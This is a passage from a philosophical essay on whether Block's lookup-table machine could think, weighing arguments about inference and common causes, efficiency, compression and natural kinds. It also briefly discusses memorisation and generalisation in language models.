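| After losing the rule for "*Fa*", or for *a* | Loses one sentence | Loses all ten sentences that contain *a* |

Evans took the 21 rules to describe a speaker only if the speaker has 20 underlying states, one for each word. Each state helps to cause the speaker's responses to the ten sentences that contain its word, so two states help to cause each response. Evans included no state for the rule about combining words. Wright explains that anyone with the right dispositions for names and predicates is already disposed to combine them correctly. Wright considers the omission a fault, because the other 20 rules are useless without the combining rule, yet Evans gives that rule nothing to describe. One could avoid the fault by building the combining rule into the predicate rules, which would leave 20 rules for 20 states.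 The rule for *F* would then cover what happens when *F* is joined to any name.

Wright also asks why evidence about learning and loss should favour the 21 rules. One could keep the 100 rules and add a claim about causes, for instance that a single brain state is involved in understanding every sentence that contains *a*. This possibility is a problem for philosophers who want to know what a theory of meaning describes, but not for functionalists, who need only the claim about causes.

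Another of Wright's suggestions matters more to them. To explain how pigeons find their way home, one might write a program that would guide a pigeon correctly and then ask how the bird's nervous system implements it. Wright sees no reason to assume that each rule in the program must correspond to exactly one state of the nervous system. If the same is true of people, a speaker could use the shared rules without having Evans's 20 states. It also becomes harder to say what a common cause is.

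### Learning, injury and belief

Some of the evidence Evans had in mind concerns behavior rather than internal structure. The whole-body lookup machine also learns, in the sense that experience changes its responses. Its makers could write its sheets so that hearing ten sentences led to understanding the other ninety, and they could also copy the person's ordinary forgetting.

Injury is different, because a blow to the head doesn't enter the brain through its sensory neurons. If an injured speaker could no longer understand any sentence containing *a*, but still understood all the others, we would learn something about the speaker's wiring that we couldn't have learned from their previous responses. An input-output functionalist can reasonably ask why the effects of a possible injury should matter to whether someone understands a sentence now. They matter only as evidence about what causes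 the speaker's present answers. Mainstream functionalists still have to explain why thinking requires those answers to have common causes.

Evans's account of belief suggests why cognition requires more than the right inputs and outputs. A rat that has become ill from some food will avoid it, and one might say that the rat believes the food is poisonous. But this "belief" only ever leads the rat to avoid the food. A person with the same belief might keep the food away from their family, give it to an enemy, or take a little every day to build up resistance. What the person does depends on what else they believe and want. On this account, a belief must be able to combine with indefinitely many other beliefs and desires.

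On its own, this observation distinguishes the rat from the person by their behaviour, and a whole-body lookup machine would behave like the person. It counts against the machine only if a single state is involved in all these uses of the belief, as the breakfast example suggested. But Evans did not think that a speaker literally believes the 21 rules, since each serves only to interpret sentences. So the tiny language shows what a common cause would be like, but not that beliefs must have one.

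Martin Davies's *Concepts, Connectionism, and the Language of Thought* outlines an argument for a language of thought that starts from our ordinary ideas of thoughts, concepts and inference. Roughly, having a concept partly means being ready to make a certain pattern of inferences. If a person makes these inferences because they fit the pattern, and not by a series of coincidences, something inside the person must be responsible for the whole pattern. Davies called this feature *causal systematicity*. It requires a common mechanism behind all the inferences from "*p*" and "if *p* then *q*" to "*q*", whatever *p* and *q* are.

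### Pelczar's parallel

Pelczar agrees that reasoning requires beliefs to depend on one another but denies that this gives mainstream functionalists an advantage. Pelczar observes that one wouldn't see anything like sentences inside a human brain, so their absence from the machine is not a reason to expect it to fail.

On the mainstream view, a person believes *p*, "if *p* then *q*" and *q* by having a brain in three states, D1, D2 and D3, that each involve its internal wiring. Pelczar calls these *deep-brain states*. The person infers *q* from the other two beliefs only if D3 depends for its existence on D1 and D2. Pelczar replaces the deep-brain states with three input-output states, S1, S2 and S3, so that the person infers *q* only if S3 depends for its existence on S1 and S2. Pelczar argues that the lookup-table machine has the same input-output states as the person, related in the same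 way, and so reasons as much as the person does.

Some kinds of dependence don't amount to inference. Suppose that forming the beliefs about the rooster somehow gives you a stroke, and the damage happens to leave you believing that the Sun is about to rise. This belief depends on the others, but you didn't infer it from them. Pelczar mentions two accounts of inference that might exclude the stroke. On one of them, you infer *q* if you believe *q* in all nearby possible worlds in which you believe *p* and "if *p* then *q*", where nearby worlds are ways things could easily have gone. The other requires that

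Pr(you believe *q* | you believe *p* and "if *p* then *q*")

is high enough. The stroke might easily have done some other damage, so it arguably fails on both accounts. It fails whether beliefs are deep-brain states or input-output states, and Pelczar concludes that the difficulty is no worse for one side than for the other.

Pelczar offers these accounts only as possibilities, and both seem to count too much as inference. Suppose you have believed since childhood that the Earth is round, and a friend persuades you that if the rooster is crowing, then the Earth is round. You then hear the rooster crow. In every nearby world you believe that the Earth is round, and the probability that you believe it is close to one. Both accounts therefore imply that you inferred from the rooster's crowing that the Earth is round.

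Both accounts also have trouble with a more reliable stroke. Suppose your brain has a fault that would make these two beliefs about the rooster always cause the same tiny stroke, which would always leave you with the belief about the Sun and do no other harm. Both accounts now count the result as an inference, although it seems no more like one than before. You would give the same answers as someone who had reasoned normally, so your answers can't explain why this isn't reasoning. Davies's requirement can, because your other inferences of this form come from a common mechanism, while this conclusion comes from a fault that only the rooster beliefs trigger.

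This seems to be the best argument for an internal requirement on inference, because it concerns someone who clearly thinks. If a special-purpose link isn't an inference in a person, a machine with only special-purpose links wouldn't infer anything either. But the argument may be persuasive partly because of the word "stroke". If the link were a healthy but unusual nerve pathway, many people would say you had found a shortcut.

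### Premises on one sheet and the conclusion on the next

The parallel also depends on whether the machine's input-output states really do stand in the same relations of dependence as a person's. Suppose, to keep things simple, that the machine receives a whole question as a single input. Part of its workbook might look like this:

| | Input | Output | Next sheet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sheet 40 | "Is the rooster crowing?" | "Yes" | 52 |
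| Sheet 40 | "If it is crowing, is the Sun about to rise?" | "Yes" | 53 |
| Sheet 40 | Silence | Silence | 41 |
| Sheet 41 | "Is the Sun about to rise?" | "Yes" | 54 |

While sheet 40 is open, the machine has S1 and S2, the dispositions to answer as someone who believes the two premises would. If nobody speaks, sheet 41 opens, and the machine acquires S3, the disposition to say that the Sun is about to rise.

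But S1 and S2 don't help cause S3, because the outputs on sheet 40 don't affect which sheet opens next. If someone changed the first "Yes" to "No", the machine would deny that the rooster was crowing, but silence would still lead it to sheet 41 and the same conclusion. Whatever makes a person ready to say that the rooster is crowing presumably also helps produce their conclusion, so removing it would affect both.

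The machine's dispositions S1 and S2 are related to S3 as a falling barometer is to a storm. Low air pressure causes both the barometer's fall and the storm, but the barometer doesn't cause the storm. Similarly, the machine's open sheet gives it S1 and S2 and also leads to the sheet that gives it S3. The nearby-worlds and probability accounts can't distinguish this from a case in which S1 and S2 cause S3. A storm is very likely when the barometer falls, and because the programmers copied someone who reasons, the machine is very likely to acquire S3 when it has S1 and S2.

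Pelczar could point out that S1 can disappear in another way. If the rooster had been silent, a different sheet would have been open, and that sheet would not have led to the conclusion about the Sun. This shows that the machine matches a person who had received different inputs. The dependence is still weak, because in the same sense there would have been no storm if the barometer hadn't fallen.

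If Pelczar instead defined the belief about the rooster more broadly, to include what the machine would be disposed to say after a silence, the premise would already include the disposition that was supposed to depend on it. A more realistic workbook wouldn't help. A spoken question lasts many moments, so the machine would pass through many sheets before answering, but the sheets that open when somebody asks about the rooster would still differ from those that open in silence.

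If the best theory of inference turns out to work only for deep-brain states, Pelczar can fall back on treating beliefs as whole-brain states that count as beliefs because of their input-output properties. Pelczar can then give practically the same account of inference as a mainstream functionalist.

This works well for people if their beliefs are separate internal states, because an input-output functionalist can then say that these states interact when people reason. The machine's whole state, by contrast, is which sheet is open. Opening sheet 40 does cause sheet 41 to open, so the fallback provides a real cause. But the belief about the rooster and the belief about what its crowing means are the same state of the machine. The conclusion therefore depends on only one state, although an inference from two premises seemed to require two.

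An input-output functionalist could respond that inference doesn't require separate causes, only that states of one kind reliably lead to states of another. On that view the machine reasons, but so does the person with the reliable stroke. If inference does require separate causes, then you reason and the machine doesn't, so reasoning isn't an input-output property and input-output functionalism is false, at least of reasoning.

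Clouseau can conclude that the butler is lying by relying on his belief about the train and not on his belief about the hotel. A machine that imitated him would follow one row of the workbook from a sheet for someone who has both beliefs to a sheet for someone who also thinks that the butler is lying. Nothing about that row would make it true that the machine had relied on one belief and not the other.

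The machine could still do everything that reveals Clouseau's reasons. If he would mention the train when asked, or hesitate on hearing that the train was running again and then remember the hotel, so would the machine. An input-output functionalist can say that relying on the belief about the train is nothing more than being disposed to respond in these ways. This view conflicts with common sense only when Clouseau relied on that belief but nothing he would ever do reveals it. Many people will think that there is still a fact about which belief he used. Denying this is a drawback of the view, but not an enormous one, and everyone may have to deny it if human brains don't keep beliefs separate either.

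### Separate beliefs in networks and brains

Ramsey and colleagues built a small network to show how a system could store information without separate beliefs. The network, called Network A, had 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit. They trained it on 16 sentences, ten true and six false, such as "Dogs have fur" and "Fish have legs". After training, its output was above 0.9 for every true sentence and below 0.1 for every false one. It also gave the right answers for "Cats have legs" and "Cats have scales", which were not in its training set.

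No part of Network A stores the information that dogs have fur. Many connections contribute to each answer, and each connection helps store information about many sentences. Ramsey and colleagues think it makes no sense to ask whether the network used one piece of information and not another. They trained Network B on the same sentences plus one more, "Fish have eggs". The two networks differed in many places, and no identifiable part of Network B contained the extra fact.

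Network A and a lookup table are opposites in how much their answers share. The table has a separate entry for every answer, while the network's answers share almost everything, so no part of the network belongs to one belief. Evans's speaker is in between, with states that each affect ten of the hundred sentences. A requirement for that kind of structure could exclude both the table and the network.

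A belief can last for years. This is a problem for one way of finding beliefs in Network A, which identifies the belief that dogs have fur with the pattern of activity in the hidden units when the network receives the sentence "Dogs have fur". That pattern exists only while the network is processing the sentence.

Ned Block and Frank Jackson each suggested, roughly, that the belief is instead a lasting disposition to produce the pattern. Ramsey and colleagues reply that such dispositions last long enough but can't act separately. When the network responds to one sentence, it also has dispositions to respond to others, and Ramsey and colleagues see no way to make sense of the claim that one of these dispositions helped produce the response and another didn't.

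This reply is about patterns in hidden units, but it applies equally to Pelczar's S1, S2 and S3, which are also dispositions. If a belief must be able to act while others are idle, a disposition of the brain's surface is a poor candidate for a belief. Pelczar can use the fallback to avoid this objection, but only for brains that have separate internal states.

Nobody has shown that all human brains work like Network A, and Ramsey and colleagues didn't claim that human memory does. They claimed that if it does, there are no such things as beliefs, just as there turned out to be no phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought burning things released. They also conceded that a network might contain separate states that nobody had yet noticed. A word processor may scatter the parts of a sentence across a computer's memory, but someone who knew the system well enough could still delete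 only that sentence. For the same reason, the absence of visible sentences in the brain isn't strong evidence that people lack a language of thought.

In *The Best Game in Town*, Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum argue that work across the cognitive sciences supports a language of thought. If they are right, people may well have the structure that Evans and Davies described. But the systematicity of human thought may not be enough to show that they do. *Explainability Through Systematicity* (2025) distinguishes four meanings of "systematicity" and argues that the conflict Fodor and Pylyshyn saw between systematicity and connectionism is only apparent.

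If psychologists found that human memory was like Network A, mainstream functionalists could conclude that nobody has beliefs, or they could give up the requirement for separate states. Giving up the requirement seems much more reasonable, because we are surer that people have beliefs and reason from them than we are of any theory of how they do it. People would then reason without separately active beliefs, so a machine's lack of such beliefs would be no objection to saying that it reasons.

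A related problem affects any argument that thinking by its nature requires a certain structure. In *Aunty's Argument and Armchair Knowledge*, Davies (2004) describes his own argument for a language of thought as relatively non-empirical. Each of us can know without experiment that we think. If we could also know without experiment that thinking requires a language of thought, we could discover from an armchair how our brains work, which is hard to believe. A defender can reply that the argument only establishes what we are committed to when we call ourselves thinkers, and that neuroscientists might show we were wrong to do so. The requirement is then no more secure than the evidence that human brains meet it.

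Even if human brains meet the requirement, it might not exclude the machines that mainstream functionalists most want to question. Davies denied that connectionist networks could have the causally systematic structure he required. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, argues that some language models can have it because their architecture differs in relevant ways from the networks Davies considered. If so, a robot controlled by such a model could work very differently from a human brain and still have the structure that inference requires.

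## Efficiency and compression

A lookup-table machine would need more storage than the universe can hold to do what a person does with a brain that weighs about three pounds. Some functionalists think this explains why the machine isn't intelligent, because part of being intelligent is solving problems without using impossible amounts of time or memory. This requirement doesn't depend on material, since a silicon brain could be as efficient as a human one. Nor does it require separate beliefs or anything like sentences in the head.

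### Search that explodes

The computer scientists Allen Newell and Herbert Simon held that the job of intelligence is to prevent an "exponential explosion of search", a remark that both Block and Pelczar discuss. Suppose, for example, that two players take turns removing one, two or three counters from a pile, and whoever takes the last counter wins. One way to choose a move is to trace every way the game could go. But the number of possible sequences of moves nearly doubles with each extra counter, from 274 with 10 counters to 121,415 with 20 and about 1.8 × 10^26 with 100.

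A player can avoid this search by writing down the best move for every size of pile. For piles of up to 100 counters, the list has only 100 entries, because the best move depends only on how many counters are left. A player can also replace the list with a rule, which is to leave the opponent a multiple of four counters whenever possible. After each of the opponent's turns, the player then takes enough counters to bring the total for the two turns to four, until the player takes the last counter.

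Computer scientists classify methods by how their cost grows with the size of the problem. A method runs in *polynomial time* if a problem of size *n* takes it no more than about *n^k* steps, for some fixed number *k*. Its cost is *exponential* if every increase in size multiplies the number of steps, as in 2^*n*. Pelczar imagines a computer that takes one step every picosecond, which is a trillionth of a second, and gives it an input of 100 digits:

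| Steps for *n* digits | Steps for 100 digits | Time at one step per picosecond |
|---|---|---|
| *n*² | 10,000 | 10 nanoseconds |
| 2^*n* | about 1.27 × 10^30 | about 40 billion years |

Pelczar's printed times, a tenth of a nanosecond and 30 billion years, are arithmetic errors, but they don't affect the point. A task is usually formally defined as feasible for a computer if it can be done in polynomial time, an idea Pelczar credits to Alan Cobham.

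### A quick search through a vast store

Pelczar accepts that the lookup-table machine relies on an explosive search strategy, because the number of spreadsheets it needs grows exponentially with the time it has to run. But a vast number of sheets doesn't mean the machine takes long to find the right one.

Suppose a machine has to determine whether a string of 100 binary digits contains an odd or an even number of 1s. A complete table needs 2^100 entries, one for each possible string. If the builders arrange the table as a tree that branches in two at every digit, the machine reaches the right entry in 100 steps, so only the storage grows exponentially with the length of the string. A one-line rule does the same job by starting with "even" and switching between "even" and "odd" at every 1.

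Taken literally, a ban on explosive search excludes Block's first machine, which searches a long list, but allows his second, which follows a tree. Block thought the tree was no more intelligent than the list. A requirement that excludes both has to limit storage as well as time.

The game with the counters has the opposite pattern. Tracing every sequence takes an enormous amount of time, but the list of best moves is short because many histories lead to the same pile, and one entry covers them all. Conversation can rarely be compressed this way, because people may later refer back to almost anything that has been said. The two-state machine that tracks odd and even is also a table, but it can handle a string of any length because it reuses the same entries. So the waste comes from giving every history its own entry, not from using a table.

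Even in the conversation tree, keeping track of the current position takes very little memory. McDermott points out that the number of bits needed to label the nodes grows only with the logarithm of the number of nodes. About 58,000 bits, or seven kilobytes, would be enough for his tree of 10^17,500 nodes. Most of the hardware would go into the circuitry that gets the machine from one node to the next. For a function chosen at random, the number of components needed grows exponentially with the number of bits, so most possible tables can't be replaced by anything much smaller. A table of a person's responses is an exception, because the person's brain produces the same responses with far fewer components.

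McDermott mentions that in the late 1990s Dowe and Hájek proposed requiring a program to be reasonably small as well as to pass the Turing test, so that it would have to compress its information about the world. Limiting size is more useful to mainstream functionalists than limiting time, because response time is already an input-output property, whereas a machine's use of memory or energy needn't show in its inputs and outputs.

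### Postponing the explosion or avoiding it

Daniel Dennett put the efficiency requirement to Block in 1978, when he responded to an early version of Block's paper at a conference. The amended definition says that intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly to any stimuli in a way that averts exponential explosion of search. Block first replied that this concedes the main point, because the amendment is about what happens inside the system. This reply is a problem for behaviourists, but mainstream functionalists can accept it.

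Block's second reply is a dilemma about the word "averts". It could mean that the system avoids exponential methods altogether. In that case, people may not be intelligent, because our brains may well use such methods and succeed only because they stop early enough. For example, if a chess player considers several replies to each move, the number of possibilities multiplies with every move, so the player looks only a few moves ahead. We are more certain that chess players think than that their brains never use an exponential method.

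Alternatively, "averts" could mean only that the system postpones the explosion for long enough. Block says that the lookup-table machine, or some variant of it, might then qualify as intelligent. Shieber's limits make it very doubtful that a table could last long enough in our universe. But even in a universe with room for the table, the weaker requirement would be useless, because any machine that works would meet it. If the machine can answer sensibly for an hour, its builders have found enough storage for an hour and so have postponed the explosion for as long as necessary.

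A chess player ignores most lines of play because they look unpromising, whereas the table covers every line. One could appeal to this difference to avoid the dilemma, but the argument would then rest on how the player recognises which lines to ignore, and no longer on efficiency.

Block also objects that the amendment is ad hoc and wouldn't exclude a computer that simulates you particle by particle. The computer starts with the position, velocity and electric charge of every particle in your body. Block assumes Newton's physics for simplicity. When words appear on a screen, the computer calculates how the light would affect your body and how your fingers would then move. It can then make a robot behave exactly as you would. Block says that while you do philosophy, the computer only calculates the paths of particles to mimic you doing it.

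The simulation would require an enormous amount of calculation, because a human body contains roughly 10^28 atoms, and about 10^56 pairs of them could affect each other at any moment. But the number of pairs doesn't increase as the conversation goes on, so the second hour takes about as much work as the first. Quantum physics would make the task far harder, because the general methods known for exact simulation on an ordinary computer require computation that grows exponentially with the number of particles. Even then, the work wouldn't grow exponentially with the length of the conversation. Whether the simulator is explosive therefore depends on whether the size of its task is measured in particles or in hours of conversation.

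If hours are the right measure, the simulator meets the efficiency requirement. If it doesn't think, then efficiency isn't sufficient for intelligence. But efficiency could still be necessary, and mainstream functionalists need only a necessary condition to exclude the table. It is also far from clear that the simulator doesn't think, since its calculations include a counterpart of everything that happens in your brain.

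Block doubted that all mindless imitators of people share any interesting kind of processing. The lookup table uses very simple processes that operate on an enormous memory, but the simulator doesn't fit this description. If Block is right, a functionalist who hopes to exclude mindless machines by banning one kind of processing may have to add a new ban for each new machine.

### Wasteful brains and rates of growth

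Pelczar rejects the efficiency requirement altogether and questions why waste should show that a lookup-table machine has no mind, rather than a mind with a wasteful brain. Warm-blooded animals use more energy than cold-blooded ones to keep their bodies at a workable temperature, but they still regulate it. Similarly, lookup-table machines might think, but less efficiently than we do.

In another example, Pelczar imagines a world where the laws of nature make a brain like ours take much more energy to run than a lookup-table machine. Usable energy is so plentiful there that people exist whose brains work exactly as ours do. They would presumably still think, just as a light bulb would still give light in a world where it used more power. Pelczar also imagines beings with the same mental abilities as ours and more efficient brains. It would be a mistake to say that we don't think because our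 brains waste energy compared with theirs, and Pelczar sees no better reason to say that the lookup-table machine doesn't think because it wastes energy compared with us.

Newell and Simon also claimed, more generally, that intelligence consists in avoiding ways of solving problems that require prohibitive amounts of resources. Pelczar objects that intelligence would then be impossible in an environment with unlimited resources. That seems absurd, since a mathematician with unlimited paper and time would still be thinking.

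These examples show that thinking doesn't require any particular level of efficiency. They are less effective against a requirement about how fast the resources needed grow as a conversation gets longer. If a being's brain used a tenth of the energy ours uses, that ratio would stay the same however long the conversation lasted, whereas the ratio of a conversation table's size to a brain's grows exponentially with the conversation's length. Pelczar is right that no level of efficiency stands out as the minimum for having a mind. But the boundary between polynomial and exponential growth does stand out, and it is the same for nearly every ordinary type of computer. The beings with more efficient brains are on the polynomial side, as we are. Even if different laws of nature made energy plentiful, there would be just as many possible strings of 100 binary digits.

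Some critics of Searle's Chinese room have argued that it seems mindless only because readers imagine something like a giant table. If a compact program could talk sensibly about anything, we would need to explain how such a small program could do so much. The explanation would probably involve representations of general ideas and abilities to learn and reason. A table's success needs no such explanation, since every answer is already stored in it. This is perhaps the most persuasive way to connect efficiency with thought. An input-output functionalist can accept it, however, by saying that compactness is a sign of a certain way of thinking, and that a system could also think without being compact.

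Making growth part of what it is to think raises a further difficulty, because a single machine doesn't have a rate of growth. A particular table has a fixed size and covers conversations up to a fixed length. Its size looks exponential only when compared with the tables needed for longer conversations. A particular brain also has a fixed size and would eventually run out of memory. Mainstream functionalists, unlike Block's behaviourist, are entitled to say that the brain would keep going if it had more memory. But they then have to explain why the way someone's brain would handle conversations that no one will ever have should affect whether that person is thinking now.

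### Memorising and knowing

Growth is at the centre of a recent attempt to measure intelligence. Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, defines the *intelligence density* of a system as

log₂ *N* / *C*,

where *N* is the number of independent outputs the system can produce and *C* is the number of bits needed to specify the system, including its stored data. Roughly, two outputs are independent if having one of them doesn't help you describe the other. On this definition, a system *memorises* a subject if *C* has to grow with the number of outputs. It *knows* the subject if *C* stays the same while the number of outputs grows without limit.

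Choi illustrates the definition with multiplication. A table of one-digit products has 100 entries of about 7 bits each. The method taught in schools needs that table and some rules for carrying, or about 800 bits in all, and works for numbers of any length. If one treats every pair of numbers as having an independent product, the densities are as follows:

| | One-digit numbers | Two-digit numbers | 100-digit numbers |
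|---|---|---|---|
| Table: size | 700 bits | 140,000 bits | over 10^202 bits |
| Table: density | 0.009 | 0.0001 | almost zero |
| School method: size | 800 bits | 800 bits | 800 bits |
| School method: density | 0.008 | 0.017 | 0.83 |

The table is slightly better for one-digit numbers but falls behind increasingly fast for longer ones. Choi calculates a density of about 10^-400 for a table that stores a response to every possible 100-word conversation with a 10,000-word vocabulary.

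Choi also uses multiplication to argue that the book of instructions in Searle's Chinese room can't be just a table. A Chinese speaker could ask for the product of any two numbers, and there are infinitely many pairs. The book is finite, so it must contain a general method.

This argument assumes that the room can answer every such question, which no person could do either, since nobody can even state a question that would take longer than a lifetime to read out. If the questions have to fit into an hour or a lifetime, a finite table can in principle cover all of them. Choi accepts that Block's challenge seems to survive when the range of questions is limited. Choi's practical test is to ask the machine something outside its stored range. That would expose a table that covers less than a person does, but not the machine Block imagined, which covers everything the person could be asked. If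 a question exposes a machine, the machine has different input-output properties from the person, so an input-output functionalist can also deny that it thinks like a person.

The objection to Block's machine must then be that its density is so low, but density is a poor guide to intelligence. A short program that repeats whatever anyone types has a far higher density than a human brain, because its description is so short. It also stays the same size while the number of its independent outputs grows without limit, so on Choi's definition it knows its subject. Choi accepts that devoted machines can have higher densities than general-purpose ones, and judges whether a system knows something by the limit, not by the density at any one size. Even so, a definition of knowledge that the repeating program meets is very easy to meet.

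It is also unclear how to measure *C*. McDermott showed that one could in principle make a conversation table by unrolling a program that models Aunt Bertha. That table has a very short description: the program and an instruction to unroll it for an hour of conversation. If *C* were the length of the shortest description, the table would have a high density and might even count as intelligent. Choi avoids this result by counting the bits in every entry. The requirement then becomes that the machine produce its answers by using a pattern that someone could state briefly. It is not enough for the answers to follow such a pattern, because the unrolled table's answers do.

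Choi says that an electronic circuit for adding numbers of up to *n* binary digits computes sums without knowing addition, because it needs more parts for longer numbers. A person who adds one column at a time with pencil and paper does know addition, according to Choi, because the person's brain stays the same size for longer sums and the paper counts as working space outside the system. But the circuit also repeats one small design, using side-by-side copies for the digits where the person reuses one mechanism at different times. That seems a small difference on which to base the claim that only the person knows how to add.

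### The puzzle of intuition

According to Pelczar, Jens Kipper holds that a system is intelligent in proportion to how much it relies on data compression, and that the lookup-table machine therefore isn't intelligent at all. Kipper's argument starts with a puzzle about board games.

Programs that play chess or Go usually combine a search function, which looks ahead at possible moves, with a *value function*, which estimates how good a position is without looking any further. Human players make a similar estimate when they see at a glance that a position is promising. People call this intuition, and it lets strong players ignore most lines of play.

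A value function resembles a lookup table, because each takes a position and returns an evaluation. In the game with the counters, a list of winning and losing piles would be a perfect value function. The value functions in chess programs are less accurate than a complete table. Most people regard intuition as a mark of intelligence and looking things up as a substitute for it, but it is odd that a method should become more intelligent by becoming less accurate.

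Kipper's solution is to require compression, which intuition involves and a lookup table lacks. A player's intuition uses a limited store of knowledge to judge a huge variety of positions, including many the player has never seen, while a complete table stores each verdict separately. So a perfectly accurate table may involve no intelligence, and intuition may be highly intelligent despite its mistakes. The requirement also fits what we know about real thinkers, since any system with limited resources has to compress information to solve complex problems. This makes it safer than a requirement that people might turn out not to meet.

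In *Compressionism*, Maguire, Mulhall and colleagues (2015) start from the functionalist idea that a system's organisation determines its mental states. They propose that data compression is the mechanism behind both intelligence and consciousness.

An input-output functionalist can explain the puzzle differently. A chess table only chooses moves, while a player with good intuition can usually also explain a plan, teach a beginner and adapt to a change in the rules. People may credit the player with more intelligence because of these other abilities, which are differences in behaviour. Testing this explanation would require imagining a table that covered those abilities too, which would be the whole-body lookup machine again. Someone who is unsure whether that machine thinks can't settle the question by consulting their opinion of chess tables.

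### Is compression only a saving?

Pelczar argues against Kipper that compression isn't necessary for intelligence. Compression is useful because it lets a system convey the same information with fewer resources, but a system can be intelligent without being efficient.

Pelczar means compression that gives short codes to common messages and long codes to rare ones. Morse code, for example, uses a single dot for the letter E. Such a code saves resources only if its designers have some idea of how often each message will come up. This kind of compression does seem only to save resources. A telegraph operator who sent every letter with a code of the same length would take longer but would understand the messages just as well.

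The example of odd and even shows another kind of compression. Half of the 2^100 answers are "odd" and half are "even", so encoding them one at a time by frequency saves nothing, and the table still needs 2^100 bits. The one-line rule replaces the whole table because it captures what makes each answer correct. Someone who discovers the rule saves space and also learns what all the cases have in common.

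A system can capture patterns without saving resources. Suppose surgeons replaced each neuron in your brain with a million neurons that together did exactly the same job. Your brain would be a million times more wasteful, but you would surely still think. This supports Pelczar's claim that saving resources isn't what matters. It doesn't count against Kipper's requirement if the requirement is meant to capture patterns, because the enlarged brain would still apply the same general knowledge to many different cases.

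Capturing a pattern clearly helps when someone has seen only some of the cases. Suppose two students study the same 1,000 strings of 100 binary digits, each with the correct answer. One memorises the answers, while the other realises that they depend on the number of 1s. Given a new string, the first student can only guess, but the second will get it right. Even a trillion memorised strings would be less than a billion-billionth of all possible strings of that length.

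But a complete table has the right answer for all 2^100 strings, so there are no new cases and generalising couldn't improve its performance. This weakens the comparison with the student who memorised answers, because the student's ignorance shows up in mistakes. If the table lacks something, that lack can't affect any of its answers.

The same understanding explains all of the second student's correct answers, whereas each answer in the table is right only because that particular entry is right. So if compression matters for reasons beyond efficiency, it seems to matter because it gives many answers a common cause. Evans and Davies had already proposed that understanding and inference require this kind of common cause, without mentioning efficiency.

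Compression is easier to achieve than a structure in which each belief has its own part. Network A, the small network that Ramsey and colleagues trained, captured some of the pattern in its training sentences, although no part of it corresponded to a single belief. Requiring compression therefore helps a functionalist exclude a lookup table without making the existence of human beliefs depend on how the brain stores them. But the requirement would also admit many systems whose internal structure is nothing like ours.

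A compression requirement is more plausible for intelligence than for belief. Seeing what different cases have in common is a large part of what people mean by intelligence, so it isn't arbitrary to call a system that never does this unintelligent. The connection with belief is much weaker. You can believe that a friend's telephone number ends in 4 without having found any pattern in telephone numbers. A being that remembered many separate facts but never noticed what they had in common would be very unintelligent, but it could still believe those facts. Compression could therefore be necessary for intelligence but not for belief.

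### Memorisation in language models

Choi classifies large language models as systems that know, because a model produces every word with the same fixed set of numerical weights, however many words it writes. Choi bases this classification on how the models work, not on a measurement of what any particular model has memorised.

A rough calculation shows that language models can't be complete lookup tables. Choi estimates that a language model has about 10^12 weights. At 16 bits each, these take up 1.6 × 10^13 bits, whereas a complete table for 100-word conversations would need about 10^403 bits. A model that can respond sensibly to even a tiny fraction of those conversations must use the same stored information for many of them.

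A model that generalises may still have memorised a great deal. It can recite a famous speech word for word and also solve an equation that nobody has written down before. Researchers can look for memorisation by checking how much of its training text a model reproduces, and for generalisation by giving it problems that weren't in that text. A single answer can involve both, as when a person recalls a formula and applies it to new numbers.

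Results of this kind help people predict where a model will fail and show what sort of system can be built. A model that had memorised nearly everything it could do would fail on many questions that a person could answer. So it would not match a person's input-output properties, and neither kind of functionalist would have to credit it with a person's mind.

But these measurements can't show that generalising is necessary for thought. Mainstream and input-output functionalists can agree that any machine people could build would have to generalise to match a person. They disagree about a machine that already has every answer and so never needs to generalise, and no such machine exists to test.

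## How much internal likeness is required

Philosophers chose inference, efficiency and compression as requirements for thinking, and then had to defend the choice. A functionalist could instead let psychologists discover how people think, and define thinking as whatever sort of processing they find. On this view, the lookup-table machine wouldn't think because it works so differently from us, and nobody would have to say in advance what it lacks.

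According to Pelczar, mainstream functionalists all agree that the lookup-table machine is too different from a human brain to have a human mind, but they disagree about what kind or degree of similarity is enough.

### Intelligence as a natural kind

The argument for leaving the matter to science comes from Putnam's work on words such as "gold" and "water". "Gold" applies to whatever shares the underlying nature of the samples that people have been calling gold, and chemists had to find out what that nature is. Philosophers call a group of things united in this way a *natural kind*. Something can seem a perfect example of a natural kind without belonging to it. A prospector may take iron pyrites for gold because it is yellow and shiny, but it is a compound of iron and sulphur.

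Besides the story of Jones and the chess grandmasters, Block gives another answer to the complaint that he has changed the meaning of "intelligent". He argues that someone can deny that pyrites is gold without changing the meaning of "gold".

This shows only that a hidden difference can matter. Many words don't name natural kinds. If you open a clock and find a quartz crystal instead of a pendulum, you still call it a clock. An input-output functionalist can say that "intelligent" is more like "clock" than "gold", just as Polger compared minds to mousetraps rather than diamonds.

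Block also imagines a critic who finds the appeal to natural kinds chauvinistic. Beings who process information differently might have their own word, "shmintelligence", for their kind of processing. They would lack intelligence and we would lack shmintelligence, and the critic sees no reason why either should be better. Block replies that the machine lacks intelligence because its processing lacks "richness", and that merely being different from us would not make it unintelligent.

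With this reply, the argument loses most of the support that science was supposed to provide. If being unlike us isn't enough to disqualify a system, the argument depends on richness, which Block couldn't define. Richness can't just be complexity, because Block thought that a computer that calculates the path of every particle in your body was arguably unintelligent too, despite the enormous amount of complicated work it does.

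Block limits the role of science further in a footnote about what to say if people turned out to search lists of strings. He thinks a word's reference depends partly on a description, not only on the nature of the samples. Moses might have been an Egyptian fig merchant who told tall tales about himself, but he could hardly have been a brick. Block would argue that searching strings does not meet the minimal description of intelligence, just as a brick does not meet the minimal description of Moses.

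This seems to imply that we would not be intelligent if we turned out to search strings. It would be more reasonable to conclude that searching strings is, surprisingly, a way of being intelligent. Scientists also couldn't have supplied the minimal description, because it is supposed to hold regardless of what they discover.

The natural-kind argument also fits badly with Block's Martians. If "intelligence" refers to the kind of processing that people have, and Martian processing belongs to another kind, then Martians aren't intelligent, a conclusion Block rejected as chauvinistic. Placing both species in one broader kind would avoid that conclusion, but psychologists can't discover how broad the kind should be just by studying people.

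### Belief as psychologists study it

Science may be more helpful with belief than with intelligence, because psychologists have theories specifically about how beliefs form and change. In 2018, the philosophers Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum used such theories to argue that believing something means standing in a certain relation to a structured internal representation, not simply having certain dispositions. They count the relation as belief because it fits the generalisations that describe how people acquire, store and change their beliefs.

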